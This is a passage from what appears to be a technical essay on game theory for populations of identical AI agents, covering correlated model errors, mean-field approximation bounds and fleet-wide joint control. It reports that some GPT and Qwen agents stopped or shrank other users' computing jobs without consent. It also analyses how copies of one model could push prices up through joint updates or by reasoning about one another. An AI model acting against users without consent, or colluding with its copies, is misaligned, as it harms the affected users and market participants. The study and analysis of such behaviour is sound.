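*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from several hundred models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 percent on the other. Random errors would have matched about a third of the time on the first and 13 percent on the second. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that choosing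 the best available models may make agents more alike.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rank job applicants. In a simulated market where 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random.

Mixing models may also do less good than the drop in correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, this happens with probability

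*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In one comparison, which read the models' judgments from their internal activations, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for the different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent. Joint errors also depend heavily on each model's accuracy. By the formula, if both models are wrong about 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering just one model's error rate to 15 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them by about as much.

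### Questions that are hard for every model

Some of this agreement may have little to do with how similar the models are. Two students who have never met will both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so their errors will be correlated. Likewise, many of the applicants every firm rejected may have been unsuited to the job.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The excess agreement mostly disappeared, and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

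But the difficulty of a question has to be estimated from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the analysis doesn't count their shared errors as excess agreement. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 similar programs that predicted people's incomes. The programs seemed independent when analyzed on their own, and their similarity became visible only when the researchers added other kinds of programs that made different mistakes. On the leaderboard with the more varied models, difficulty and subject matter did not explain some of the clustering by developer and model family.

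They also prove that *any* pattern of agreement can come from independent choices, given a rich enough set of hidden common factors. Whether agents count as independent therefore depends on which common factors the analysis includes.

Errors that the copies share act as a common shock to the market if the agents' forecast doesn't allow for them. This is true whether the errors come from a vendor's training data or from the difficulty of the problem. The source does matter for the remedy, because switching some agents to another vendor's model helps only with errors that the other model doesn't make.

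### Signals that send agents different ways

Correlation is not always harmful. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) describes games in which a random device picks a combination of actions and tells each player only their own suggested action. The result is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by deviating from their suggestion while the others follow theirs.

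A traffic light is a device of this kind. In an example from *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (2026), two drivers meet at an intersection. If both go, each loses 5. A driver who stops loses 1 whatever the other does, and a driver who goes while the other stops gains 1. If a signal picks one driver at random to go, each driver's average loss is zero, and neither can do better by disobeying it. Without a signal, in the equilibrium where both drivers go with the same probability, each goes a third of the time and loses 1 on average.

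Aumann shows that signals can also achieve more than taking turns between ordinary equilibria. In one of his games, two players each choose to be bold or cautious. Each gets 6 if both are cautious and nothing if both are bold. If only one is bold, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. The device picks with equal probability among the three combinations in which at least one player is cautious, and tells each player only their own part. A player told to be cautious knows the other is equally likely to be bold or cautious, and so expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from being bold. Each player averages 5, compared with 4.67 when they randomize independently in equilibrium.

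*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a simple version for software agents, in which all agents read one shared random number and a table assigns each agent an action for every value of that number. The two-server experiment had a shared number but no such table. Sol's copies all applied the same rule to the number, so they chose the same server.

With a table, the nine agents could have finished all eight jobs. Suppose the agents are arranged in a circle and the shared number picks one of them. That agent and its neighbor on the right go to B, and the other seven go to A. An agent sent to A has a 6/7 chance of success, compared with 2/3 if it went to B instead. An agent sent to B is certain to succeed, but would have a 3/4 chance at A. No agent gains by switching. Over many rounds, each agent finishes a job 89 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent in the equilibrium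 without a signal.

In this scheme, when one agent goes to A, the others are slightly less likely to, so their choices are negatively correlated rather than independent. On the two roads, an exact split of *n* drivers gives ρ = −1/(*n* − 1), and the travel-time formula then gives exactly 60 minutes. Yang's proofs assume independent shocks, but mainly to show that the aggregate stays close to its forecast, and an assignment like this keeps it closer than independent draws could.

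Agents can also learn such a table. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (2014), Cigler and Faltings study identical agents that compete for radio channels, where two transmissions on the same channel both fail. All agents see the same meaningless signal, such as the last digits of a stock price. For each value of the signal, an agent starts with a random channel. After a collision, it gives up that channel with some probability, then watches for a free one. The agents provably settle on a collision-free arrangement for each value, and the more values the signal has, the more evenly they share the channels.

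This works because each agent makes its own random choices while learning and records the outcome in its own table. Each copy of a deployed model would need its own lasting memory to do the same. Cigler and Faltings also assume that agents are willing to cooperate, since an agent that never gave up its channel could drive the others off it.

Assigning places in the circle is simpler, but it requires someone to number the copies. An operator can number its own. The platform would have to number copies that work for different users, because the identifiers already in their prompts might have been created in the same millisecond.

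## How many agents are enough, and what happens when payoffs jump

If the copies of a model act independently and share an equilibrium policy, Yang's theorems guarantee that each loses little by ignoring the others' states, provided the population is large enough. Thirty firms seemed to be enough in one pricing game. Other games may need billions of agents, and in some games where payoffs jump, no number is enough.

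### How errors in the forecast grow

In a one-period game, the only error in the forecast of the aggregate is sampling error. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of agents, so halving it takes four times as many agents. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) simulated one-period games with 20, 100 and 1,000 learning agents, and agents in the larger populations ended up with less to gain from deviating.

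In a longer game, errors carry over from one period to the next. If each step multiplies an error by *L*, an initial error of 1/√*n* grows to *L*<sup>*T*</sup>/√*n* after *T* steps. With *L* = 2, *T* = 10 and *n* = 10,000, this is 1,024/100, or about 10. The bound is useless here because a share of the population can't be off by more than 1.

Each step also adds a sampling error of its own, so the total is at most about (1 + *L* + … + *L*<sup>*T*</sup>)/√*n*. After ten steps, this gives:

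| *L* | Bound on the error with 10,000 agents | Agents needed for a bound of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | 1,600 |
| 1 | 11 points | 48,400 |
| 1.5 | over 100 points | 12 million |
| 2 | over 100 points | 1.7 billion |

If *L* is below 1, the bound never exceeds 1/(1 − *L*) times the error of a single step, however long the game lasts. In the queue from the earlier examples, *L* is 0.8 while the service is at capacity, so the errors could add up to at most five times the single-step error. Because independent errors partly cancel, the total would typically be about 1.7 times the single-step error.

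*L* depends on how the agents respond as well as on the rules of the market. In the two-road run where a split of 29 to 21 became 48 to 2 in one step, the distance from an even split grew almost sixfold, from 4 cars to 23.

### Upper and lower bounds

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, calculated how an agent's possible gain from deviating depends on population size. They assume finitely many states and actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and agents that affect one another only through the distribution of states. Payoffs and transitions must be *Lipschitz*, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in this distribution. Yang's weaker conditions rule out jumps but allow arbitrarily steep responses.

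Suppose all agents follow the equilibrium policy of the idealized game for *T* periods. Then no agent can gain more than a constant times

*T*²(1 + *L* + … + *L*<sup>*T*−1</sup>)/√*n*

by switching to another state-to-action policy. Here *L* is a limit on how much one period can multiply the difference between two distributions of states. The bound grows as *T*³ when *L* is 1 and exponentially when *L* is larger.

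Yardim and colleagues also show that a better proof could not remove the exponential growth in general. They construct a game with six states and two actions in which the agents start evenly split between two sides. The idealized game has a unique equilibrium, where agents choose actions at random and the population stays evenly split. But any small imbalance between the sides grows about fivefold every two steps.

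With 10,000 agents, chance might put 50.5 percent of them on one side. The larger side then grows to 52.5 percent, 62.5 percent and 100 percent within six steps. With a million agents, a typical imbalance is a tenth as large, but this delays the outcome by only four steps. Once all the agents are on the same side, the equilibrium policy no longer suits the situation, and the loss from following it is proportional to the time remaining.

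In this game, unless *n* is at least proportional to 2<sup>*T*</sup>, every agent can gain an amount proportional to *T* by deviating. Ignoring the constant, preventing this requires about a million agents for 20 periods and a billion for 30. The proof also suggests that in long games another policy, the same in every period, would leave agents little to gain per period from deviating. So the finite game may have a good shared policy that the idealized game does not reveal.

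This is a worst case, and many markets are milder. If an agent's next state doesn't depend on the aggregate, differences between distributions never grow, and the *T*³ bound applies. Commuters might fit this case, because traffic affects their travel times but they start from home every morning regardless. Sellers don't, because a firm's remaining stock depends on its rivals' prices.

### Games without a fixed end

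For discounted games that go on forever, Yardim and colleagues prove a bound proportional to (1 − *α*)<sup>−3</sup>/√*n*, where *α* is the discount factor. It requires that no policy can move two distributions of states further apart. Here too, the bound is weaker when agents are more patient. An agent's total payoff can't exceed 1/(1 − *α*), and if the unknown constant is 1, the bound is below that maximum only with more than 10,000 agents when *α* is 0.9 and more than 100 million when *α* is 0.99.

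Without the condition on distributions, the loss can shrink much more slowly than 1/√*n*. For any *α* above about 0.71, there is a game where an agent can gain at least a constant times *n*<sup>−log₂(1/*α*)</sup>. Halving this amount takes about 96 times as many agents when *α* is 0.9 and about 12,000 times as many when *α* is 0.95. The loss still goes to zero eventually, which is consistent with Yang's result for such games. But in the limit as *α* approaches 1, the lower bound stops shrinking with *n*.

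Saldi (2019), in *Discrete-time average-cost mean-field games on Polish spaces*, studies agents that don't discount and care only about their long-run average cost. He proves that the equilibrium policy of the idealized game is an ε-equilibrium in large populations, but only if transitions don't depend on the aggregate. He also assumes that every period brings some chance of a partial reset, which moves an agent to a new state regardless of its old state and its action. The theorem doesn't give the number of agents needed.

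Later work has mostly controlled the growth of errors by adding assumptions. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for thousands of agents from recorded data, gives a bound for games of fixed length that grows only as *T*²/√*n*. The formula still contains the exponential part, as a constant that the paper assumes is bounded.

### Finding the equilibrium can be hard

A vendor also has to find the equilibrium policy before deploying it. Yardim and colleagues prove that in general this is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with many players, a problem that researchers expect has no efficient algorithm. Finding the policy is hard even in two-period games where the aggregate doesn't affect transitions. In games without a fixed end, just finding a distribution that stays constant under a given policy is equally hard.

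Efficient methods exist for some games, for example when transitions don't depend on the aggregate and payoffs are "monotone", meaning roughly that options become less attractive as more agents choose them. Another approach is to give agents a bonus for randomizing. *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Yan, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows that with such a bonus and enough discounting, repeated updates are guaranteed to converge under a condition that doesn't get stricter as the game gets longer. But the bonus changes the game, so the result is generally not an exact equilibrium of the original one.

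### A service that fails at half load

These results assume that payoffs don't jump. Suppose a computing service fails completely when more than half of all agents request it. Each agent has a job with probability one half, independently of the others. An agent that requests the service gains 1 if it works and loses 2 if it fails.

In a continuum, exactly half the agents have a job. If they all make a request, the service is at its limit but still works, and each of them gains 1. No single agent can overload it, so "make a request if you have a job" is an equilibrium policy.

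In a finite population, the number of agents with a job varies, and it is above half the population about as often as it is below. An agent that makes a request fails with probability exactly one half whenever the number of agents is even. Its expected payoff is ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, so it would do better by never making a request, and the gain is the same with 100 agents as with 10,000.

With 10,000 agents, the share making a request is still predictable, usually within a percentage point of 50 percent. But any excess over one half changes the payoff from 1 to −2, so an agent can forecast the share closely and be wrong about the payoff.

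A jump does less harm if the equilibrium is away from it. If the service could handle 51 percent of the agents, a request would fail 42 percent of the time with 100 agents, 2.3 percent of the time with 10,000 and practically never with a million. A large population therefore needs a much smaller margin to operate safely than a small population does.

Agents that learn from experience may use up this margin. In the El Farol bar problem, people enjoy the bar only if attendance stays below a threshold, and they decide whether to go by predicting attendance from past weeks. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that attendance tends to hover near the threshold, with large fluctuations. After a quiet period, more people expect the bar to be quiet again and go.

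The same problem affects the coin-flip benchmark that Mori and Johnson use for safety, because it makes average demand exactly equal to capacity. When capacity is half the number of agents, the system is overloaded 31 percent of the time with four agents, 46 percent with 100 and 49.6 percent with 10,000. With more agents, overloads become smaller relative to capacity but more frequent, which is bad if any overload makes the system fail.

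### Capacity limits and margin calls

A capacity limit doesn't have to make payoffs jump. In the earlier queue, the service chose among requests by lottery when there were too many, so one more request only slightly lowered everyone's chance of success. A platform that rations its capacity this way satisfies the continuity conditions, which a crash at the limit would violate.

Margin calls are another source of jumps. When the value of a borrower's investments falls too far, the broker demands more money and may sell the investments if the borrower doesn't provide it. A borrower close to the limit can therefore lose a position after a tiny fall in the price. If borrowers have very different limits, only a few are close to theirs at any given price, and total sales still change gradually. But copies of one model that all borrow the same amount against the same investment would reach their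 limits together, and the forced sales would push the price down further.

### Prizes for the top half

Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Mean Field Contest with Singularity*, study a contest in which each player privately watches a score that moves at random and decides when to stop. A player whose score reaches zero is out, and each player's reward depends on the rank of their final score. They prove that the equilibrium policy of the idealized game is an ε-equilibrium in every large enough population, for any ε above zero, if and only if the reward changes continuously with rank.

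For example, suppose every player starts with a score of 1, each score is as likely to rise as to fall, and the top half of the players each win a prize of 2. With a continuum of players, everyone continues until their score reaches 2 or 0. Exactly half reach 2, so the average prize is 1.

Suppose one player in a finite contest stops at 0.01 instead of going to zero. Its chance of reaching 2 is still 49.7 percent. If it doesn't reach 2, it ranks above everyone who went to zero, so it wins a prize whenever somewhat fewer than half the others reached 2. In a large contest, this happens about half the time. Its expected prize is therefore about 1.5 instead of 1, however large the contest is. In the continuum, a player who ended at 0.01 would win nothing, because exactly half the population would always rank above it.

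Winner-take-all markets have similar cut-offs, for instance when a website shows only the ten highest-ranked sellers on its first page. The website could soften the jump in payoffs by reducing sellers' exposure gradually as their rank falls.

An organizer who relies on the idealized game, with its continuum of players, can also choose the wrong prizes. To make the median player's final score as high as possible in that game, the organizer should give equal prizes to exactly the top half. In a finite contest, the best design rewards slightly more players. With 1,024 players, the best number of prizes is still more than 9 percent higher than 512. Nutz and Zhang find that an organizer who uses the idealized design anyway gets a worse result as the contest grows, eventually only half of what the best design would achieve.

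The approximation can work even when rewards jump, as it does in a ranking game by Ankirchner and colleagues that Nutz and Zhang mention. In that game, players above a certain rank get a reward and the rest get nothing. Players can choose how much their scores fluctuate but can't stop them from fluctuating, so the final scores have a smooth distribution without the gap that the player at 0.01 exploited.

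### Small changes in a prompt

When states are continuous, Yang's theorems also require that agents in nearly the same state almost always act alike. For an agent that reads its state in a prompt, it isn't obvious which prompts count as nearly the same.

In the two-server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues tested two layouts of the same status report. Twelve agents had unfinished jobs, and server A had recovered, but the delayed report did not show it yet. The agents were told in their instructions that A might recover. The compact layout gave one observation time for both servers. The expanded layout gave the same capacities, labelled them as delayed, and included a separate time for each server and an empty list of confirmations.

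| Model | Agents choosing A, compact layout | Agents choosing A, expanded layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.4% | 99.3% |

In a separate test, adding only the individual observation times raised the share of agents choosing A by 92 percentage points for Luna and 71 for Haiku. When the instructions did not explain that A might recover, no agent chose A under either layout.

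With the expanded layout, Haiku's agents responded more strongly than Luna's but did worse as a group. Nearly all of them chose A, and they finished 6.1 of the 8 jobs the servers could have handled in that round. Luna's agents used both servers and finished 7.5.

Layout is not part of an agent's state in Yang's model, so this result does not directly violate the continuity condition. But it shows that a policy tested with one layout may differ greatly with another. A model that reacts so sharply to how a number is presented might also react sharply to a small change in the number itself, but this experiment did not test that.

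### Twenty agents and two incentives

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether a population of agents responds smoothly to incentives. Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment, which appeared in July 2026. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions on a line, numbered 0 to 15. One reward rose from zero at position 0 to a peak of 12*g* at position 12. A separate bonus, *γ*, was available only at the target, position 0. Agents could also see their neighbors' positions and earned a little extra for matching them.

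Under the theory being tested, the agents' average distance from the target should be proportional to *Vg*/*γ*, where *V* is the variance of their positions, so a slightly larger bonus should bring them slightly closer to the target. This requires the agents to stay spread out, and Qian set the minimum variance at 5.31, a quarter of what random positions would give.

The variance stayed below this minimum in all 72 runs, and its median was zero. In the three conditions where the bonus was larger than 12*g*, all twenty agents were at the target in every measured round. In the other six conditions, they mostly gathered near position 12. Near the boundary, chance could decide the outcome. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended near the peak and one near the target.

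Because no condition met the minimum, the formal verdict was "cannot answer". Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model had failed, one because the incentives were too weak to stand out from the noise and the other because the agents scattered almost at random whatever the incentives were. Qian concludes that none of the populations tested had the smooth response that the theory assumes. The main experiment covers only one model and one simple environment.

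Qian uses "mean-field regime" to mean a population that noise keeps spread out and whose average position responds in proportion to incentives. Yang's continuity conditions instead hold the incentives fixed and limit how much an agent's payoff and next state can change when the aggregate changes slightly. The best action may still switch abruptly when the incentives change. If we ignore the extra payment for matching neighbors, any agent that maximized its reward in this experiment would have moved from position 12 to position 0 as soon as the bonus exceeded 12*g*. A population gathered in one place is also easy to predict and may well be in equilibrium.

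The one run of the eight that ended near the target is a bigger problem for the theorems. It used the same model and incentives as the other seven, so a forecast of the aggregate that was right for those would have been badly wrong for this one. Agents earned more by joining their neighbors, so small early differences may have grown, as in Yardim and colleagues' example. Twenty agents are too few to tell whether chance would still decide the outcome among thousands.

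## Dominant participants, and fleets run by one operator

The bounds on population size assume that each of *n* agents makes up 1/*n* of the aggregate. In many real markets, a few sellers are far larger than the rest, and a small seller that ignores them can lose a lot even if there are many other small sellers.

Suppose one large seller on a platform is out of stock in half of all weeks, at random. Small sellers can then get 12 dollars a unit, compared with 8 dollars when the large seller has stock. Storing a unit costs 1 dollar a week. A small seller that ignores the large one should sell at once, for 10 dollars on average. A small seller that tracks the large one's stock would wait for a 12-dollar week. It makes 12 dollars if it starts in such a week and 10 dollars on average if it starts in an 8-dollar week, because it then pays for two weeks of storage on average. Its overall average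 is 11 dollars, or 10 percent more than if it ignored the large seller, whether there are a hundred small sellers or a million.

### Oblivious equilibrium and the light-tail condition

In *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) studied how unequal firms can be before this becomes a problem. In their model, a firm's state is the quality of its product. Each period, it decides whether to stay in the market and how much to invest in quality, and new firms can pay to enter. A firm's profit depends on its own quality and the number of rivals at each quality level.

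They propose *oblivious equilibrium*, in which each firm considers only its own state and the long-run average state of the industry. Because that average is constant, a firm's strategy is a fixed rule for choosing an action based on its own state. The strategy must be the best one if the industry stays at the average, and the firms' strategies must together produce that average. New firms enter until they can expect only to break even.

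Oblivious equilibrium is close to Hopenhayn's stationary equilibrium, but it applies to a finite number of firms. *Industry Dynamics* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2010) shows that as the market grows, oblivious equilibria approach the stationary equilibria of a model with infinitely many firms, if very large firms are rare enough.

That proviso is also central to the 2008 result. One might expect oblivious strategies to be nearly optimal whenever there are many firms, but Weintraub and colleagues point out that this fails in concentrated markets, and give Microsoft's position in the software industry as an example. They therefore add a *light-tail condition*. Let *g*(*x*) be the largest relative change in any firm's profit, per unit of change in the share of firms at quality level *x*. This number is usually higher for better firms, because they take more business from their rivals. Let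 *X* be the quality of a randomly chosen firm. For every ε > 0, there must be a quality level *z* such that

E[*g*(*X*) · 1{*X* > *z*}] ≤ ε

in markets of every size. The indicator 1{*X* > *z*} is 1 for firms above *z* and 0 for the rest, so the left side measures the influence of the firms above *z*, weighted by how rare they are. The same *z* has to work as the market grows, which prevents the largest firms from gaining influence along the way.

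In a standard model of consumer demand, the condition holds if the average firm size stays below some fixed limit in markets of every size. Very unequal firm sizes can still satisfy it, including log-normal distributions, where the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. The condition fails for a Pareto distribution with parameter 1, where one firm in ten is at least ten times the minimum size, one in a hundred is at least a hundred times, and so on, which makes the average infinite.

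As the number of firms grows, the largest firm's share shrinks much faster with the log-normal distribution than with the Pareto distribution. If the logarithm of size has a standard deviation of 1, the largest log-normal firm typically has about 0.3 percent of the market among 10,000 firms and less than 0.01 percent among a million. With the Pareto distribution, the largest firm typically has about 13 percent among 10,000 firms and about 9 percent among a million.

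If the light-tail condition and some technical assumptions hold, a firm's average gain from abandoning its oblivious strategy goes to zero as the market grows. This is true even if the firm switches to a strategy that tracks every rival, a case Yang's theorems do not cover. The average is over the conditions that usually arise in the industry, so a firm may still decide badly in unusual ones. Adlakha, Johari and colleagues, in *Oblivious Equilibrium for Large-Scale Stochastic Games with Unbounded Costs*, extend the result to costs that can grow without limit, such as the square of an error. The extension also requires the light-tail condition to hold for *g*².

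The number of firms needed varies a lot. In companion computations, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy found one industry where the approximation worked even though the four largest firms had nearly the whole market, and another where it didn't work well until there were over a thousand firms.

### Why some markets stay fragmented

The light-tail condition is a condition on the equilibrium, so checking it requires finding the equilibrium first. Adlakha and colleagues instead give conditions on costs, demand and technology under which every stationary equilibrium has a light tail. They generally require a form of decreasing returns, in which the larger a firm already is, the less it gains from growing further. They work through three cases.

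In the first, firms invest in quality, which declines at random if they don't. Revenue is proportional to (*x* + 1)<sup>*θ*</sup>, where *θ* is how much customers care about quality. If *θ* is 0.5, going from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1 raises this factor by 0.41, but going from 99 to 100 raises it by only 0.05. Investment costs the same at every level, so it eventually stops being worthwhile, and very large firms are rare. If *θ* is 1 or more, each step is worth at least as much as the previous one. A leading firm may then keep investing however large it gets, and there may be no stationary equilibrium.

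Firms may also improve by imitating better rivals, but these spillovers must be too weak to offset the decline in quality by themselves. For example, suppose a firm's quality falls with probability 0.1 per period and improves with probability *e*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the firm's own investment plus the spillovers. The spillovers must then add less than 0.11 to *e*. If they could add 0.2, a firm that invested nothing itself could still improve in 17 percent of periods. Adlakha and colleagues suggest that in such a market a few firms might grow very large while many others stayed small and imitated them.

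With learning by doing, a firm's costs fall as it gains experience from production, and experience fades over time. The requirement is that a very experienced firm loses experience on average, even when it produces as much as its current profits justify. If its experience kept growing, the firm could keep pulling ahead, and so could a pricing agent that improved with every sale.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a market that violates them won't necessarily concentrate.

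### Tracking only the largest firms

If a market has dominant firms, the smaller firms can track them and ignore one another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes this approach, which Benkard, Jeziorski and Weintraub developed in 2015 for industries with a few leaders and many small competitors. It still avoids most of the computation needed to track every firm. With ten firms and 20 quality levels, a strategy that depends on every firm's state has to cover more than 10 trillion combinations. A strategy that depends only on a small firm's own state and one leader's state has to cover 400, or 8,000 with two leaders.

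The forecast for the small firms then has to depend on what the leaders have done, because all the small firms react to them. Chance events at a leader act as a common shock to all the small firms. A small firm must also be able to observe the leader's state, which is easy if that state is a published price and harder if it is warehouse stock.

The size that matters for a fleet is the size of the operator that decides for the copies. If one company sets prices for 600 of the 1,000 shops in a market, smaller sellers face a single competitor with 600 shops. They may then need to track a fact about the company rather than about any one shop, such as which version of the model the company is running.

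### One decision for many copies

Yang's theorems concern what one agent could gain by changing its policy while all the others keep theirs. This fits copies that work for different users, each of whom can change their own agent's instructions or switch to a competing product, but not copies run by one operator that can change them all at once. Even when no copy could gain by changing its policy alone, the operator may gain a great deal by changing them all.

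In a Cournot market, 100 sellers have no costs and choose how much to sell. The price is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is total sales. If the others sell *R* in total, a seller who sells *q* earns *q*(1 − *R* − *q*), which is highest at *q* = (1 − *R*)/2. When all 100 follow this rule, each sells 1/101 and the price is also 1/101, or about 0.01. An operator that maximized the joint profit of all 100 would sell 0.5 in total, at a price of 0.5.

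Suppose the operator runs only 50 of the sellers. It behaves like one large seller, so the market in effect has 51 participants, and each sells 1/52.

| Who decides | Price | Joint profit of the 50 copies | Joint profit of the other 50 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 separately | 0.0099 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| One operator for 50 copies, the rest separately | 0.0192 | 0.0004 | 0.0185 |
| One operator for all 100 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

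When one operator jointly controls half the market, the price nearly doubles, but the operator loses more than 90 percent of its profit. The operator sells less to keep the price up, and the other sellers sell more in response. In this market, joint control pays only if it covers at least 92 of the 100 sellers.

The operator would do better to let its copies compete, even with one another, than to have them all cut their sales. Cutting their sales roughly in half would raise their joint profit from 0.0049 to 0.064 if the others kept their sales unchanged, but the gain disappears once the others respond. If the copies competed, their combined sales would be about 0.495, almost exactly what the operator would choose if it could publicly commit to an amount before the others decided.

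These numbers depend on sellers choosing quantities. When sellers instead set prices for somewhat different products, competitors often respond to a price increase by raising their own, so joint control of part of the market is more likely to be profitable.

### Joint rewards and joint updates

An operator can also control the copies jointly without giving them orders, by training them on their combined profit. In the Cournot market, 100 copies trained this way would learn to sell 0.005 each and earn 0.0025 each. If they worked for different users, this would not be an equilibrium, because a user whose agent alone switched to selling about 0.25 would earn 0.064, some 25 times as much. Users would have a strong reason to change their agents' instructions if they could.

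A vendor that never trains on joint profit may still raise prices through the way it tests updates. Suppose all 100 copies start at equilibrium, each selling 1/101, and the vendor considers an update that makes a copy sell 10 percent less. If it tries the update on one copy, that copy's profit falls by 1 percent. If it updates all the copies and compares profits before and after, each copy's profit rises almost tenfold, and the price is 11 times as high. Testing on single copies therefore favors policies close to equilibrium, while comparing results for the whole fleet favors high prices, even if nobody at the vendor intends them.

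Joint control differs from tacit collusion between separate firms. Copies under joint control don't need threats to keep prices high, because none of them decides for itself. Weintraub and colleagues note that oblivious equilibrium can't describe tacit collusion.

Joint control can also help users without hurting anyone else. In the one-period queue with costly requests, the 0.6 policy is an equilibrium, but it leaves waiting agents no better off than if they made no requests, because the failed requests use up all the gains. An operator could lower the probability to 0.4, so that requests matched capacity and nearly all succeeded. An agent with a job would then gain about 13 percent of the job's value on average. But a single agent that always made a request would gain 33 percent, so this policy, too, would be unstable if users could change it on their own.

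### Separate agents compared with one coordinator

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent per user with a single *coordinator*, an agent that received every user's request. They used 77 scenarios in four environments:

- 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computation that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their fixes merged before a software release, but the testing machines can't check all of them in time.
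- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move routine appointments to fit them in.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a special request.

The users in a scenario had different goals, and all the agents in a team ran the same model. The table gives results for two Anthropic models when separate agents could exchange messages. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

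| Environment | Opus 5, separate | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth environment, the coordinator honored the special request about twice as often as the separate agents. Without messages, separate agents rarely honored it, and in the computing environment they achieved 7 percent of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

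A lower group score doesn't show that the agents were out of equilibrium. A group can do badly even when no member can gain by deviating, as in the queue with costly requests, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't measure what one agent could have gained. In the computing environment, the score counted important jobs more heavily, so an agent that pushed through its own user's minor job could lower the score while serving its user well. The coordinator also had the advantages of knowing everyone's requests and being able to decide for everyone.

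Still, some of the failures clearly didn't serve the agents' own users. As teams in the computing environment grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

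GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group as a whole may have gained at the expense of the affected users.

In the clinic, the coordinator's advantage was small for three of the five models when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. GPT-5.6-terra's separate agents succeeded in 89.6 percent of these cases and its coordinator in 89.9 percent. But when the facts arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's separate agents succeeded in 57 percent of cases and its coordinator in 93 percent. Opus 5 agents did better without messages (81 percent) than with them (69.5 percent), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

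Separate agents sometimes beat the coordinator when they had suitable instructions. In the clinic, telling them not to put off urgent patients, to act on what they heard from other callers and to book before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. In the computing environment, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and ranked the other agents' jobs by value. Teams of four and eight agents with this lead outperformed the coordinator. In the group orders, letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, but a software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 percent for trying again.

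These teams had at most 52 members, and in most environments a single agent could use up much of the shared resource, so they aren't evidence about markets where every agent is negligible. The teams do show that copies of one model don't act as a single participant just because they are copies. The copies achieve the results of joint control only if someone gives them shared information, a common goal or a procedure.

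### When a copy knows that the others are copies

Copies might also cooperate without an operator, if each one takes into account that the others reason as it does. Suppose that all 100 sellers in the Cournot market use copies of the same model, with the same instructions and information, and that each copy knows this. The reasoning that leads one copy to an amount will then lead the others to the same amount. If they all choose 1/101, each earns about 0.0001, and if they all choose 1/200, each earns 0.0025. According to one argument, a copy should choose 1/200, because it will never be the only one to deviate and so should consider only outcomes in which everyone chooses alike.

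*Evidential decision theory* evaluates the choice this way, judging an action by what one should expect given that one takes it. *Causal decision theory* judges an action only by what it brings about. Its defenders reply that a copy can use the similarity to predict what the other 99 will probably do, but its choice has no effect on them. If the others sell 1/200 each, this copy can earn 25 times as much by selling about 0.25 as by selling 1/200. If they sell 1/101 each, it should also sell 1/101.

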